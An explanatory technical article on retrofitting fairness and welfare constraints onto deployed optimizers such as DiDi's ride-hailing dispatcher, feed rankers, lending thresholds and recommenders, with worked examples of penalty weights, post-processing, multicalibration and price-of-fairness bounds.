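# Adding fairness and welfare constraints to deployed optimization systems without retraining

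## Deployed optimizers and the places where a constraint can be added

A production optimizer is a live system that repeatedly chooses matches, rankings or prices to maximize goals its operator has set. Ride-hailing companies use one to pair drivers with passengers, social networks to rank the posts in a user's feed, and advertising platforms to decide which ad fills a slot. The goals are mostly commercial, such as completed trips, revenue, clicks and time spent. Usually there are several, and the operator decides how much of one to give up for another.

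Those goals only partly cover the interests of the people affected. A dispatcher that maximizes total driver income can leave the drivers in one district with very little. A company, a court or a city may want to impose a requirement on a system that is already running, for instance that drivers in every district earn a minimum amount, or that passengers from every neighbourhood have a similar chance of getting a ride. One way to do this is retraining, which means refitting the system's learned models with a changed objective or new data. The other is a retrofit, which adds the requirement and leaves the learned models unchanged.

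Retraining is slower than retrofitting, and the operator may have to do it many times. *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems* (Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh, 2023) describes an earlier fair-dispatch method by Raman, Shah and Dickerson that built fairness into the training of a neural network. Any change in how much fairness should count, however small, meant retraining the network from the beginning. With a retrofit, the operator could make that change by editing a setting, if the system is built in a way that allows it.

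### Scoring and choosing

Many production optimizers work in two stages. Learned models score the options, and a decision step then turns the scores into a match, ranking or auction result. Kumar and colleagues observe that ride-sharing algorithms differ considerably in how they learn the value of a match, but many then use those values in an integer linear program, which finds the best combination of yes-or-no choices under linear constraints. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* describes a similar process for a social feed, in which models make predictions about posts, and the system then computes a relevance score for about 500 of them and sorts them by that score.

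For a feed, the decision step can be little more than a sort. Dispatch requires more than sorting because the same driver may be the best choice for two nearby passengers but can only go to one of them.

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022), published by the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi, gives an unusually full account of the company's dispatcher. The system took over dispatch in a major international city in December 2021, after live tests in which driver income rose by about 1.3%. Every two seconds it gathers the open orders and available drivers and lists the possible pairs. A classifier trained on past trips estimates the probability that each match would end in a completed ride, and the system drops pairs below a threshold. It gives each remaining pair a weight, then uses the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching method, to find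 the set of pairs with the highest total weight in which no driver or order appears twice.

The weight is where the commercial goals meet. In simplified notation, it is

E = p × (a·R + b·L − c·F)

Here p is the completion probability and R is the fare, smoothed over recent orders from the same place. L is the change in location value, which the dispatcher computes with a value function. This function is a learned estimate of the income a driver at a given location can expect over the rest of the day, with later income slightly discounted. L is the discounted value of the drop-off point minus the value of the driver's current location. F is a slot for a penalty. The weights a, b and c set how much each part counts.

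L makes the dispatcher account for what happens after a trip, but it can also cause a district to fall behind. A trip that ends where new orders are plentiful gets credit for the driver's next few hours, so a passenger going to a quiet suburb is a less attractive match at the same fare.

DiDi's engineers deliberately left F open, so it can represent pickup distance, waiting time or any other quantity the business wants to discourage. The tuned version used pickup distance. The engineers set the penalty weights separately for each city by searching on a simulator, and the weights for two cities differed more than a hundredfold. In one, c rose from 0.002 at the start of the day to 0.004 at the end, and in the other it rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

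For a pair with p = 0.8, R = 0.6, L = 0.5 and F = 0.7, the second city's morning weights (a = 0.76, b = 0.24 and c = 0.22) give a match weight of 0.34. Raising only c, to 0.55, reduces the match weight to 0.15, low enough that the solver may well prefer another driver. The value function does not change in this calculation, and F does not appear in DiDi's rule for updating it, which uses only fares, completion probabilities and the values of other locations. An engineer could replace pickup distance with, say, the amount by which a driver's income so far today exceeds the fleet average, and the dispatcher would then favour drivers who had earned less.

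The completion probability multiplies the whole bracket, so a match that will probably fall through would carry only part of its penalty. DiDi rescales R, L and F to lie between 0 and 1, measuring each against its own recent average and spread. If every income gap in the city doubled, the rescaled penalty would eventually return to roughly its earlier level. A fixed c therefore discourages matches that are unfair by the city's current standards and does not correspond to a fixed sum of money. Because F cannot exceed 1, the penalty can reduce the bracket by at most c, so a high enough fare can outweigh it unless c is very large.

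### Four places for a constraint

F enters at the decision step, which is the most direct place for a retrofit. At this step, Kumar and colleagues give each passenger request a bonus proportional to how far the passenger's group falls below the average service rate, and they give each driver's possible assignments a bonus that grows with the driver's income shortfall. Groups and drivers above the average get a deduction, unless the operator turns deductions off. This is close to literally "without retraining", because the learned values go into the solver as before and only the arithmetic around them changes.

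A single two-second batch is too short to deliver a decent hourly wage or equal service across a city. Kumar and colleagues therefore update the historical record after every round of matching and use it to make each batch bring the system slightly closer to parity. They also call the method myopic, since its value function accounts for future trips but no part of the system accounts for future fairness.

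A controller is a separate component that tracks a running total and adjusts a setting to keep it on target. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes one in Facebook's Horizon platform. For each possible notification, a neural network estimates two Q-values, the future return from sending it and the future return from dropping it. The difference between them gives a probability of sending. A feedback controller then adjusts a threshold on that probability to keep the overall sending rate close to that of the system Horizon replaced, a target the network does not use.

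Like DiDi, Horizon combines several business metrics using a set of weights, but it applies them during training to form the reward the network learns from. Changing those weights means fitting the network again. DiDi's weights a, b and c sit outside the value function, so changes to them take effect in the next batch. An operator can therefore adjust a system's weights without retraining only if they are applied after training.

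For a fairness requirement, a controller could raise the penalty weight while the system violates the requirement and lower it while the system meets it. Engineers call such a weight a multiplier. This approach depends on measuring the right quantity quickly enough. DiDi designed a controller to adjust the threshold for dropping doubtful pairs according to the city's completion and answer rates, but could not deploy it at large scale because the infrastructure had no simple way to report those rates with little delay. Hourly pay by district or waiting times by neighbourhood would probably be harder to report, since completion and answer rates are among the most basic figures a ride-hailing company has.

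Controllers can themselves be learned models. *EXHOLD* (2026) describes one in DiDi's live matching system that decides whether to hold back a candidate pair of driver and order, and for how long. It replaced several prediction models and a set of hand-made threshold rules. Its successor, *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026), learns its policy (the rule for choosing an action in each state) from a different training signal, but keeps the same layer of guardrails between the policy's choice and the actual holding time. The guardrails stayed in place when the learned part changed, which is an encouraging precedent for constraints. With a learned controller, however, "without retraining" means only that the old models stay as they are, and the new component may need plenty of training of its own.

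The next place to add a constraint is the final output. Changing a trained model's outputs without changing the model is called post-processing. Meta does something similar when it balances the mix of content in Feed so that a user does not see several videos in a row. That rule concerns variety rather than fairness, but a rule about whose posts appear near the top could take the same form. In dispatch, post-processing would mean swapping matches after the solver has finished. Where the decision step only sorts items, constraining that step is nearly the same as constraining the output. Post-processing leaves both the models and the solver unchanged, but it can only rearrange what the earlier stages supply. According to Rawat, YouTube's recommender first draws up a short list from a catalogue of millions of videos and then ranks that list with a separate model. Adjusting the final ranking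 therefore cannot help a video that was left off the list.

Rules can also come from outside the system. A city can set minimum pay for drivers or limit their hours, and the company can comply without changing its dispatch code. In this case, "without retraining" means only that the rule does not require retraining. The company may still respond by changing its weights, retraining its models or altering who may log in and when, and the city does not control that choice.

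All of this depends on the division between scoring and choosing, which may not last. *GenMatch* (2026) describes a ride-hailing dispatcher that generates matches end to end, arguing that separate stages have inconsistent objectives, and reports a live test of it. Such a system has no obvious equivalent of the open slot in DiDi's formula. Post-processing and outside rules would still be available, but a requirement on the choice itself would probably have to be added through training.

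### Value functions that keep learning

DiDi's value function keeps changing while it is in use, although the phrase "without retraining" suggests a finished model. The function is a table with one number per location, starting from zero. The dispatcher updates it every ten seconds from the latest assignments, before the rides finish, using the estimated probability of completion in place of the outcome.

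Adding a penalty changes the assignments, which are the data the value table learns from. *Pattern Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Order Dispatching* (2021) describes the general pattern as a loop that estimates the value of each state from the data, chooses the matches that look best by those values, collects new data, and repeats. The table estimates the value of each location under the current matching rule, so changing the rule also changes the correct values.

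Suppose a fairness term steers better orders to drivers who wait in an outlying district. Recorded earnings there rise, and so does the district's location value. The dispatcher now scores trips that end in the district higher, which helps the district's passengers. But L subtracts the value of the driver's current location, so drivers already waiting there score slightly lower as candidates than drivers elsewhere, which cancels part of the fairness term. The formula doesn't give the size of these effects, so they have to be measured.

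This is still a retrofit in a reasonable sense, because nobody has changed what the value function tries to estimate or ordered a new fit. The learning continues by the same rule as before, but we can't assume the learned values stay the same. Horizon, which retrains its network every day on data from its own decisions, would be a similar but slower case. Kumar and colleagues added their bonuses to a value function that a neural network had already learned, so their evidence comes from a cleaner and somewhat different setting than a live dispatcher.

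Even a model that stays fixed can lose accuracy. DiDi trained its completion classifier on matches produced by the old rules. If a new penalty sends drivers on kinds of trips they seldom received before, the classifier's training data has fewer examples of such matches.

### Fairness and welfare

Fairness concerns how outcomes are distributed among people, and welfare concerns how well they do. The two are easy to confuse because the same policy often aims at both, but a change can be an improvement on a common measure of one and not the other.

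Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Kumar and colleagues use it as their proxy for unfairness and base their bonuses on which assignments would reduce it fastest. The Gini index is the average gap between all pairs of people divided by twice the mean. It is 0 for perfect equality and near 1 when one person in a large group has everything. Max-min fairness considers only the worst-off person, and the goal is to make that person's outcome as good as possible.

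Alpha-fairness is a family of objectives with a parameter, α. Each objective sums u^(1−α)/(1−α) over everyone's outcome u, or the logarithm of u when α is 1. A larger α gives more weight to people who have little. As Glazner and Leshem (2026) summarize in *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities*, α = 0 maximizes the total, α = 1 gives proportional fairness, and max-min fairness is the limit as α grows without bound.

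Three drivers are enough to show the differences.

| Hourly pay of three drivers | Total | Variance | Gini index | Lowest pay | Alpha-fairness at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 | 60 | 67 | 0.22 | 10 | 8.7 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 120 | 267 | 0.22 | 20 | 10.8 |

The change from the top row to the middle row is levelling down. Pay becomes equal because the better-off drivers lose, and nobody gains. Variance and the Gini index both fall to zero, their best possible value. In the bottom row, everyone earns twice as much as in the top row, and variance is four times as high.

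Monotonicity separates the measures that can go wrong in this way from those that cannot. A measure is monotonic if it never gets worse when everyone does at least as well as before. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026), which applies its method to taxi pricing and relocation, requires this condition. Max-min fairness and alpha-fairness satisfy it. Variance and the Gini index do not, since a raise for the best-paid driver alone makes both of them worse. The paper does use the generalized Gini function, which is different from the Gini index. It is a weighted average of everyone's outcomes with the largest weights on the people who do worst, so it rises when people gain.

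The choice of constraint matters in a retrofit because a system required to reduce variance in drivers' pay can comply by withholding good trips from high earners. Withholding those trips would not by itself help the system keep pay above a floor.

### Penalty weights and floors

When goals conflict, the outcomes worth considering are those in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. This set is called the Pareto front. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) gives a real example from the food-delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, using a snapshot of one city with 349 orders and 284 couriers. When the dispatcher prioritized reducing delays, deliveries were delayed by a total of 144 minutes and couriers spent 381 minutes traveling to pickups. When it prioritized reducing travel, travel fell to 286 minutes but delay rose to 368. Other settings gave results in between. No setting was best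 on both measures, so someone has to choose which one to use.

An operator can choose a trade-off between two goals by setting a penalty weight, a fixed number that converts the second goal into units of the main one. The operator can instead set a constraint, which requires some quantity to stay above or below a given level, however much breaking it would improve the main objective. Often a constraint has a matching weight that gives the same result, but a small invented case shows how the two can differ.

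Suppose a dispatcher can run one of three plans. Revenue is indexed to 100 for the most profitable plan, and pay is the hourly pay of drivers in an outlying district. The operator maximizes revenue plus a weight times pay.

| Plan | Revenue | Pay | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 1 | Score at weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 105 | 110 | 115 |
| B | 88 | 18 | 97 | 106 | 115 |
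| C | 80 | 30 | 95 | 110 | 125 |

All three plans are on the Pareto front, but no weight makes B the best choice. B beats A only when the weight is above 1.5, and it beats C only when the weight is below two-thirds. If an operator slowly raises the weight from zero, the optimizer keeps choosing A until the weight reaches 1. It then switches to C, so pay triples and revenue falls by a fifth.

A weighted sum can reach only the points on the outer edge of the set, and B lies inside that edge, below the straight line from A to C on a chart of revenue against pay. At B's pay of 18, the line is at a revenue of 92, while B's revenue is 88. Ceyhan calls such points unsupported and notes that weighted sums can miss them whenever the options are discrete, as assignments of drivers to orders always are. According to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), weighted sums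 find only the two ends of a front that bends inward along its whole length.

Now drop the weight and require pay of at least 15. A is out, B and C qualify, and B brings in more revenue, so the dispatcher runs B. The cost is the 12 points between 100 and 88. As a share of the unconstrained result this is the price of fairness, here 12%. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) credits the concept to Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, who defined it as the share of total utility lost by choosing a fair solution over the one with the highest total. Putting revenue in place of total utility keeps the ratio and changes whose loss it counts. (All this holds among single plans; a dispatcher that could alternate between A and C over time would have further choices.)

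The 12% loss in revenue may fall mostly on drivers outside the outlying district. If revenue means total fares and the platform keeps a quarter of them, drivers as a group lose nine of the twelve points, even though drivers in the outlying district are better off.

A constraint can rule out every plan, as a floor of 35 would here, whereas a penalty weight always leaves one to choose. The software also has to support constraints. Ceyhan reports that Just Eat Takeaway's live dispatcher accepts weights or a strict order of priority among its goals, but not bounds on them. Given the three plans above, a dispatcher with those settings would choose A if revenue came first and C if pay came first. With weights it would also choose either A or C, so getting B would require changing the solver.

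## One-shot decisions: what theory allows after training, and what fairness can cost

A solver that accepts constraints is still limited by the scores it receives, which engineers usually fit before anyone has thought of the new requirement. Theory is most useful here for one-shot decisions, in which no choice affects a later one. The standard example is a bank deciding on loan applications. A single two-second batch of ride matches is fairly close to one-shot, though ride dispatch as a whole is not, because every match moves a driver to another part of town.

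### A separate threshold for each group

Suppose a bank's model gives every applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the bank lends to anyone above 0.5. Among applicants who would repay, the bank might approve 80% in one group and 60% in another. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed correcting such gaps after training by keeping the model and picking a separate threshold for each group.

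Their criterion of equalized odds requires two rates to be the same in every group. In this example, the true positive rate is the share of good borrowers who get a loan, and the false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers who get one. A looser criterion, equal opportunity, requires only the true positive rates to match.

Within one group, lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises both rates from 0 to 1 and traces a curve. The bank can reach other combinations by choosing at random between two thresholds, so each group has a region of attainable pairs of rates. Equalized odds requires every group to have the same pair of rates, so that pair must lie where the regions overlap. The method picks the pair in the overlap with the lowest expected loss.

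Cruz and Hardt (2023) explain in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that exact equality can leave every group but one with less accurate decisions than its scores would support, because the bank has to randomize some of them. This is a form of levelling down, in which a good borrower from a group the model predicts well could be denied a loan at random. Hardt and colleagues argue that the approach improves incentives, since poor predictions now hurt the decision maker instead of the disadvantaged group, and the decision maker can respond by making the model more accurate. The argument is weaker for an operator who chose a retrofit to avoid changing the model.

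An operator who tolerates a small gap can avoid much of the waste. Cruz and Hardt provide a linear program that finds the best thresholds when the rates may differ by up to a chosen amount. In their illustration, a tolerance of 0.05 was enough to remove the randomization.

The method also depends on knowing who belongs to which group. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) describes the original setting as having two groups and a yes-or-no decision, and its review of the method assumes that the group is known for every case. A ride-hailing company knows where a passenger is waiting but may have no record of the passenger's race, so a constraint by district is much easier to impose this way than one by race.

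### What a yes-or-no output loses

Equalized odds depends only on how predictions, outcomes and group membership vary together. A correction based only on those quantities uses no other information about a person. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that a predictor corrected this way can be far worse than the best fair one.

Some invented numbers illustrate their counterexample. Half of all applicants repay. Group membership matches the outcome 95% of the time, with group 1 mostly repaying and group 0 mostly defaulting. Having a steady job matches the outcome 90% of the time and is independent of group among people with the same outcome.

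| Group | Steady job | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.99 |
| 1 | No | 0.68 |
| 0 | Yes | 0.32 |
| 0 | No | 0.01 |

In one lending example, a model trained to minimize yes-or-no errors approves everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. Its output reveals only group membership, so a correction based on that output can't distinguish two members of the same group. Equalized odds therefore forces the same approval rate on both groups, whatever the outcome. The corrected rule is right half the time, no better than approving everybody. Lending to people with steady jobs would have been right 90% of the time and would have satisfied equalized odds exactly.

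Suppose the bank had kept the scores in the last column. It could then approve exactly the people with steady jobs by setting a threshold of 0.8 for group 1 and 0.2 for group 0. The model's scores contained the information needed to do this, but rounding them to yes or no removed it.

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, take the negative result as a reason to post-process scores instead of final classifications. This doesn't completely solve the problem, because Woodworth and colleagues also found that a gap can remain when the model comes from a restricted class, even with a training objective of the kind that normally yields usable probabilities. If the model was too simple to capture who has a steady job, no threshold will recover that information. It is still advisable, and easy, for an operator to keep the raw scores available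 at the decision step, as DiDi's dispatcher does with its completion probabilities.

### Scores that are right within each group

Raw scores help only if they are accurate for the groups in question. A predictor is calibrated if its scores are right on average, so that about 60% of the cases it scores at 0.6 turn out positive. For example, a completion classifier might give a score of 0.6 to 200 possible matches, half in a northern district and half in a southern one. If 120 of them would end in completed rides, the classifier is calibrated over these cases. But if 70 of those rides are in the north and 50 in the south, the score is too low for the north and too high for the south.

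Suppose the city later requires equal numbers of completed rides in the two districts. Because the scores are identical, the dispatcher makes equal numbers of matches and appears to comply, but the south gets five completed rides for every seven in the north. Changing the scores to 0.7 for the north and 0.5 for the south would fix this, but someone has to collect outcomes by district to discover the problem.

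Multicalibration requires a predictor to be calibrated on many subpopulations at once. In the form that Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues (2022), in *Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization*, give, one first fixes a collection C of functions. In the simplest case each function c picks out a set of people, with c(x) = 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The predictor p is multicalibrated, up to an error ε, if every c in C satisfies

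Σ_v | E[ (y − v) · c(x) · 1(p(x) = v) ] | ≤ ε

The variable x is a person's features, and y is the outcome, which is 0 or 1. The sum runs over the possible scores v, and the last factor limits each term to the people who received that score. In the two-district example, the left side is 0 for the whole city and 0.05 for either district.

An omnipredictor is a single predictor that an operator can later post-process for any of a wide family of losses, which are formulas for how bad each action turns out to be. Gopalan and colleagues introduced the idea and showed that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor when there are no constraints. Their method turns each person's score into an action separately. This doesn't work with constraints such as a fixed treatment budget, because whether one more patient can be treated depends on how many others are being treated.

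Hu and colleagues avoid this problem by using a simulated population. They keep each real person's features but draw the outcome at random with the predicted probability. The operator then solves the whole constrained problem on this population, as if the predictions were true. When the loss and the constraints depend only on a person's group, the action and the outcome, the best rule for the simulated population needs only each person's group and score.

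A rule that meets its constraints on simulated outcomes also approximately meets them on real ones, because the scores are calibrated within each group. Among people in the same group with the same score, real outcomes average out to that score. Every average that the loss and constraints depend on is therefore the same in reality as in the simulation, apart from a small error.

Up to the error terms, retraining within the class of models that the predictor's training took into account would not have produced a better rule that satisfies the new constraints. For any rival rule in that class, a stronger form of multicalibration makes the predictions right on average within each group, among the people for whom the rival takes the same action. The rival's loss and constraint values are then also the same in the simulation as in reality. If the rival satisfies the new constraints, the operator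 could have chosen it in the simulation, so the rule the operator found there is at least as good.

The loss and the constraints can be chosen after training, but the groups and the class of rivals must be fixed beforehand, because the training procedure has to check the predictor against them. For example, if a city introduces a constraint on wheelchair users, it gets no guarantee from a predictor that was multicalibrated only by district.

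Real groups overlap, and this raises the cost. Hu and colleagues assume that each person belongs to exactly one group, so ten overlapping categories could mean 1,024 separate combinations. Globus-Harris and colleagues avoid this for a narrower problem, which is to minimize classification errors under common fairness constraints. They show that one parameter per category is enough. For equal false positive rates, one can work out from their formulation that the rule accepts a person whose score is at least

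(1 + Λ) / (2 + Λ), where Λ = Σ_g λ_g · (g(x) − β_g)

Here g(x) is 1 if the person belongs to category g, β_g is the category's share of all true negatives, and λ_g is a penalty on false positives in that category. With no constraints, Λ is zero and the threshold is one half. The threshold rises to 0.6 at Λ = 0.5 and falls to a third at Λ = −0.5. Finding the λ values takes a modest amount of data on people's features and no new outcome data.

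Their definition of fairness allows large gaps for small groups. It takes the difference between a group's false positive rate and the average, multiplies it by the share of the population that consists of true negatives from that group, and requires the product to stay within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.005, a group whose true negatives make up 1% of the population could have a false positive rate 50 percentage points from the average and still pass. The weighting reflects the difficulty of estimating rates for small groups, but an operator should not report such a result as equal treatment. Globus-Harris and colleagues also note that US consumer lending law bars lenders from directly considering race in live decisions, which would rule out setting loan thresholds by race.

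A group constraint does not determine who inside the group benefits. Hu and colleagues describe a lender whose loss function penalises repaid loans to members of the protected group, so the lender could meet its quota by choosing the members most likely to default. They prove that loss functions with a natural monotonicity property instead favour the higher-scoring members of each group. In a retrofit, the original commercial objective ranks the members of the group, so a platform told to serve a district may comply by serving the district's most profitable passengers.

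The guarantees concern constraints on averages over a population. A dispatcher must also ensure that no driver receives two orders. This constrains each driver individually, so the theorems do not apply directly to matching. They are still a good reason to check a dispatcher's scores group by group before adding a constraint.

### A large test against fairness-aware training

Few deployed predictors have been proven multicalibrated. Cruz and Hardt tested whether post-processing is good enough in practice, using ordinary models and public data.

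Their main experiments used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey, a US census survey: income, commuting time, public health coverage, moving house and employment. The protected groups were the four largest racial categories in the data. They also ran tests with two groups and on a survey of medical spending. In total, they trained about 11,000 models on datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows.

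Cruz and Hardt compared 20 methods. Four were standard learners, including gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The others paired such learners with techniques that change the training data or procedure to make the resulting model fairer. For each task, they trained 50 versions of every method with different settings, 1,000 models in all.

Earlier comparisons often compared post-processing at exact equality with methods that had reached only approximate equality, an easier target. They also started different methods from base models of different quality, so a method could perform better because its base model was better.

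Unprocessing deals with the second flaw. It keeps the scores of a model trained for fairness but chooses group thresholds for accuracy alone, which produces an unconstrained version of the model. Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models for a task and picked the one with the highest accuracy on validation data. They then post-processed that single model to meet a range of limits on the gap in error rates between groups, in steps of 0.01, and compared the results with every original model on fresh test data.

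In every scenario, the single post-processed model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. Changing thresholds on one set of scores was enough to reach the whole measured Pareto front between accuracy and equal error rates. One of the better training-based methods also took about ten times as long to fit as the plain boosted trees.

The experiment supports post-processing the most accurate model one can train, which may not be the model already deployed. The winning model was an ordinary boosted-tree model on the income and health coverage tasks, but on the other three tasks it was a boosted-tree model trained with one of the fairness techniques. Cruz and Hardt attribute this to those techniques having produced more accurate scores, possibly because they used more computing time. An operator whose live model is much less accurate than the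 best it could train could therefore still gain from retraining, mainly through better predictions.

The result is compatible with the 2017 counterexample because that counterexample relied on a model that output only yes or no, while this experiment thresholded continuous scores. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that if a predictor is close to the best possible one in squared error, post-processing it is close to optimal among all predictors with equal error rates. Boosted trees probably come close to the best possible predictor on survey tables of this kind. Cruz and Hardt did not test images, text, ranking, matching or decisions that change later data.

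### Bounds on the price of fairness

Even a retrofit that makes the best possible use of the scores can substantially worsen results on the main objective, because the requirement itself may conflict with that objective. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) derived worst-case bounds on this loss, called the price of fairness, for proportional fairness and max-min fairness.

Their simplest bounds need two assumptions. The set of attainable outcomes must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. And every party must have the same maximum, the most it could get if the system served it alone. With n parties, the price of fairness is then at most

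- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n for proportional fairness
- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² for max-min fairness.

*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* later showed that the max-min bound is exact under these assumptions, and that the proportional bound is slightly too high unless n is a perfect square.

| Parties | Proportional fairness, 2011 bound | Proportional fairness, exact bound | Max-min fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
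| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

An ordinary allocation problem can produce the worst case for four parties. Suppose four districts share a fleet, and full service is worth 1 to each district's residents. Fully serving either of the two central districts takes half the fleet. Fully serving either of the two outlying districts takes the whole fleet, because the trips are long. The highest total value is 2, which comes from fully serving both central districts and ignoring the others.

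Proportional fairness gives each district a quarter of the fleet, which yields 0.5 for each central district and 0.25 for each outlying one. The total is 1.5, and the price of fairness is 25%. Max-min fairness brings every district to one third, for a total of 1.33 and a price of 33%. In both cases the central districts bear the whole loss. Fairness lowers the total this much because serving the outlying districts takes twice as much of the fleet as serving the central ones.

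The bounds apply to a fully fair allocation, but a retrofit can use a partly fair one. If the fleet follows the proportional plan half the time and the highest-total plan the other half, the outlying districts get 0.125 each and the total is 12.5% below its maximum. Because the total is a plain sum, moving a given fraction of the way to the fair plan reduces it by at most that fraction of the full reduction.

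The limit on how much proportional fairness can reduce the total depends heavily on who counts as a party. If the parties are two neighbourhoods, the loss can't exceed 6.7%. For ten districts the limit is nearly half, and for 10,000 individual drivers it is 98%, which is too loose to be of much use to an operator.

The assumption of equal maximums also tends to fail on platforms, because a full-time driver at the airport can earn much more than a part-time driver in a suburb. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that the bounds rise as the maximums become more unequal, and are highest when one party has a very large maximum and all the others have very small ones. In this setting, max-min fairness gives each party the same fraction of its own maximum, so it would not guarantee the suburban driver a decent wage.

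Worst-case bounds are useful for ruling out disasters, but they are poor forecasts of actual losses, which can be far lower. The paper cites work by Dickerson and colleagues on kidney exchange, in which patients with incompatible donors trade donors. The price of fairness in the standard model was small.

### Guarantees when requests arrive one at a time

The bounds so far assume that the operator can see the whole problem before deciding, but a ride-hailing dispatcher has to assign drivers without knowing who will request a ride next. Xu and Xu (2024), in *Exploring the Tradeoff Between System Profit and Income Equality Among Ride-hailing Drivers*, prove guarantees for profit and fairness in this setting.

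They are concerned with passengers who cancel when they see the driver's name and photo. They cite 2017 figures in which Black drivers for Uber and Lyft earned $13.96 an hour, against $16.08 for other drivers, and attribute part of such gaps to discriminatory cancellations. Off-peak, when drivers are plentiful, a platform that maximizes profit has a reason to send passengers the drivers they are least likely to reject, and those drivers then get most of the work.

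In the model, requests arrive at random from a known distribution, and the dispatcher must assign or reject each one immediately. A passenger accepts a driver with a known probability that depends on both their types, and leaves after a set number of failed assignments. Profit is the expected total from accepted rides. Fairness is measured as the expected number of accepted rides per driver in the worst-off driver type. Xu and Xu treat this as income equality, but it counts rides, not earnings, so a group that received only short, cheap trips could look equal.

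Before service starts, the algorithm solves two linear programs, one for the most profitable plan and one for the fairest. When a request arrives, it follows the profitable plan with probability s and the fair plan otherwise. It also marks some free drivers as unavailable at random, to keep each driver's chance of being free at a planned level. This guarantees at least 0.46s of the best profit and 0.46(1 − s) of the best fairness achievable when all requests are known in advance. Without the random marking, 0.316 replaces 0.46 in both guarantees.

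With an even split, the operator is guaranteed only 23% of each goal. Most of the shortfall would remain without fairness, since an operator that cared only about profit would still be guaranteed just 46%. Xu and Xu prove that no algorithm can guarantee more than 51% of either goal against their benchmarks, and that the two guaranteed fractions cannot add up to more than 1. With the even split they add up to 0.46, so a better algorithm may exist.

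Only the drop from 46% to 23% comes from fairness. Those figures are guarantees for the worst possible market, and typical profits may fall by much less. Off-peak, the drivers whom passengers prefer would also lose rides to the others.

Nanda and colleagues (2020) studied the corresponding problem for passengers at peak hours, when there are more requests than drivers. Passengers then compete with each other for rides, so helping one group means leaving others without a ride, whereas off-peak fairness mostly moves work between drivers.

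An operator can change the probability s at any time, but the acceptance rates are harder to obtain. To use the algorithm as described, the company would need to estimate how often passengers from each demographic group reject drivers from every other group.

### Several recommendations at once

In some settings, fairness appears not to make results worse for users. Greenwood and colleagues found this for recommendations when each user receives a single item and users far outnumber producers. For example, a system might recommend one song to each of 1,000 listeners, choosing among 10 artists. If tastes vary enough, it can give every artist 100 listeners who would have wanted that artist anyway.

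In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested whether the result still holds when each user gets a list. They applied the constraint after training, in a re-ranking step. A trained recommender scores the relevance of every item to every user, and a solver then chooses k items per user while ensuring that every producer appears a minimum number of times. They varied this minimum from zero to the highest level that the available slots allow, using MovieLens film ratings, Amazon product reviews and a synthetic market.

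Raising the floor barely changed average relevance when each user got one recommendation, but with ten per user, the highest floor reduced it by 15% to 25%, depending on the dataset. Users then see items that suit them less, while producers who would otherwise have gone unseen benefit.

Seputis and colleagues attribute this to the variety of users' tastes. A little-known producer usually has a few users for whom it is nearly the top choice, and one slot per user is enough to recommend it to them. A list of ten has to include weaker matches in any case. If users also agree on the same few favourites, every forced appearance displaces something they would have preferred, and the losses add up over the list.

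Part of the contrast may come from the sizes of the matrices. The full MovieLens matrix has 943 users and 1,680 films. If each user gets one whole recommendation, at least 737 films cannot appear, so the highest possible floor is zero and the constraint has no effect. If Seputis and colleagues used the full matrix for this test, the flat result for MovieLens was unavoidable. The Amazon and synthetic matrices have equal numbers of users and producers, so even with single recommendations the highest floor requires every producer to appear once. Near-zero loss on those matrices is better evidence that fairness can be achieved without loss.

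These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2011 bounds. The bounds measure how much a group loses in total when it shares more fairly among its own members, whereas here users get less relevant results so that producers are treated more fairly. Retrofits on two-sided platforms will often involve this kind of trade-off between groups, and reporting only one side's average would hide which side bore the loss.

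Averages over users can also hide differences between groups of users. When the solver maximized average relevance, or the relevance for the worst-off individual, some groups received 20% to 40% less relevance than others. Seputis and colleagues had it instead minimize the average loss among the worst-served groups, a measure called conditional value at risk. This narrowed the differences with little loss elsewhere.

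An approximate solver can also break a constraint. Exact optimization becomes slow on large markets, so the study tested approximations on 500 users and 500 producers from the Amazon data. Allowing fractional recommendations and then keeping the k largest for each user gave the same average relevance as the exact method and violated no constraint. Another method, which rounded at random, left 7% of producers below their floor when users received ten items. An operator that has promised a floor would need to check the final lists as well as the optimizer's settings.

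The study found that moderate floors, at roughly 30% to 60% of the maximum, could improve simulated business results, including the share of stock sold. When recommendations concentrate on a few popular products, those sell out early and later users see items they can no longer buy. Spreading exposure across more products prevents some of this.

The other measure was the total value of sales. Seputis and colleagues set each producer's value in inverse proportion to its popularity, so showing less popular producers more often raises the total almost by construction. They say that the gain results from this choice and is not evidence about revenue on a real platform.

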